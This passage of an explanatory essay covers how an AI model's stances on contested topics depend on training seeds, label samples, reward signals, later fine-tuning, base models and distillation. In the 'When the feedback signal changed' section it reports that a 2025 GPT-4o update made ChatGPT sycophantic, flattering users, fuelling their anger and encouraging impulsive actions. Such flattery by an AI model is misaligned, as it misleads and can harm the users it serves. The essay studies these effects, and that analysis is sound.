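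*Why2Speak* (2026), which measured how much a model's behavior depended on its reasoning, is less reassuring. Three reinforcement learning runs that differed only in their seeds gave values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant on its own. A researcher with only one run could have reported a significant effect in either direction. Neither paper measured stances, but a 51–49 stance is presumably much more likely to change with the seed than an 80–20 one.

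### A refreshed set of labels

Developers also collect new labels between versions. If 55% of the annotator population favors the supportive answer, its share among 60 new labels will usually fall between 42% and 68%. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that models are sensitive to changes in this range. On questions outside the training data, the models' lean shifted with the label mixture mainly between 30% and 70% and changed little outside that range.

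On questions that the training data covered, the models turned a small majority in the data into a larger one in their answers. The effect was stronger when training ended with SFT or DPO than when it ended with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. All the training examples were opinion questions, so 60 labels in an ordinary dataset would probably have a weaker effect.

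Broad values seem to depend less on which labels are used. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on two preference datasets with no overlap and measured how the models scored words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "love". The choice of dataset made little difference to the scores.

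### When the feedback signal changed

Changing the kind of feedback can do more damage than drawing a new sample of the same kind. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

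A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering one 2 points above the frank one. If user feedback has 10% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.7. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, even though the labels are the same.

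Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Most internal tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no experiment separating their effects from that of the clicks.

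A search for labels on any one topic would not have found this cause. The standard stance test might have missed the effect too. A sycophantic model may support immigration when talking to users who favor it and oppose it when talking to those who don't, while its average stance on neutral questions stays the same. An audit should therefore include prompts in which users state their own views.

### Later fine-tuning

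Whether later training changes a stance depends on the method. Liu and colleagues trained 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained them again. A second round of SFT with a roughly even mixture brought every copy back to balance. DPO with an even mixture left them close to where they started, and the most partisan copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. When the training included GRPO, no mixture restored balance in some copies. A stance from SFT can therefore survive a later preference stage in which the topic's labels are evenly split.

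When a model acquired its stance also affects how stable that stance is. Some of the Llama models that ended up leaning Republican had been neutral after their first training stage, while others had leaned Republican from the start. One later change to the models' weights flipped 36% of answers in the first group and 20% in the second. Testing only the finished model would not reveal this difference.

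Further training can also push a model back toward its pretraining, which Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call elasticity. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive movie reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the first kind of training started out better but got worse faster, before leveling off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The paper's theory compares the two datasets to connected springs:

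$$|\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pre}}\approx|\mathcal{D}_{\text{align}}|\,\Delta_{\text{align}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the size of the pretraining or alignment dataset, and $\Delta$ is how far the model's fit to that dataset shifts under further training. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data shifts about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. This result depends on a simplified model of training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that later examples are most likely to trigger a reversion when they differ sharply from the model's predictions.

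Ji and colleagues tested sentiment and safety, where the new behavior conflicted with pretraining. A stance may involve no such conflict. Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished model on all eight policies that Ceron and colleagues studied, so reverting toward the base model would change those stances little. Elasticity would be a bigger threat to a stance that feedback labels had created against the base model's lean, such as deliberate neutrality.

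### A new base model

Switching to a new base model can change a stance even if the developer reuses every label. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. The two base models already differed in this way after pretraining alone. Narrowing the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and even then Qwen still differed from the other two. In another team's reward models, a large gap persisted after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

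Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets of their two models and found that the pattern of biases depended more on the base model than on the data. This suggests that it would be hard to give two different base models the same stance with a few dozen labels, although the result doesn't directly concern a contested question.

For the same reason, a deciding set found in one model may not decide the stance of another. Removing seven supportive labels reverses the 33–27 split from earlier. For that split, the table shows the exact solution of the training objective, with $\beta=0.1$, for three SFT models that start with different odds of giving a supportive rather than a neutral answer.

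| Odds before preference training | With all 60 labels | Without the seven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 1 to 2.7 | 1 to 29 |
| 1 to 4 | 1.9 to 1 | 1 to 5.8 |
| 4 to 1 | 30 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

The seven labels determine which answer is more common only in the middle row. In the other two rows, the starting point already determines it. The examples that matter most also differ between real models, so a different set of seven labels might be decisive for the next model.

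A stance can also pass to a new model without the labels that caused it. Liu and colleagues used their Llama models as teachers for smaller Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. The students picked up the teachers' leanings even though the teaching material contained no explicit opinion questions. An auditor who searched only a student's training data for labels about immigration might find none, because the labels that decided its stance were in the teacher's data.
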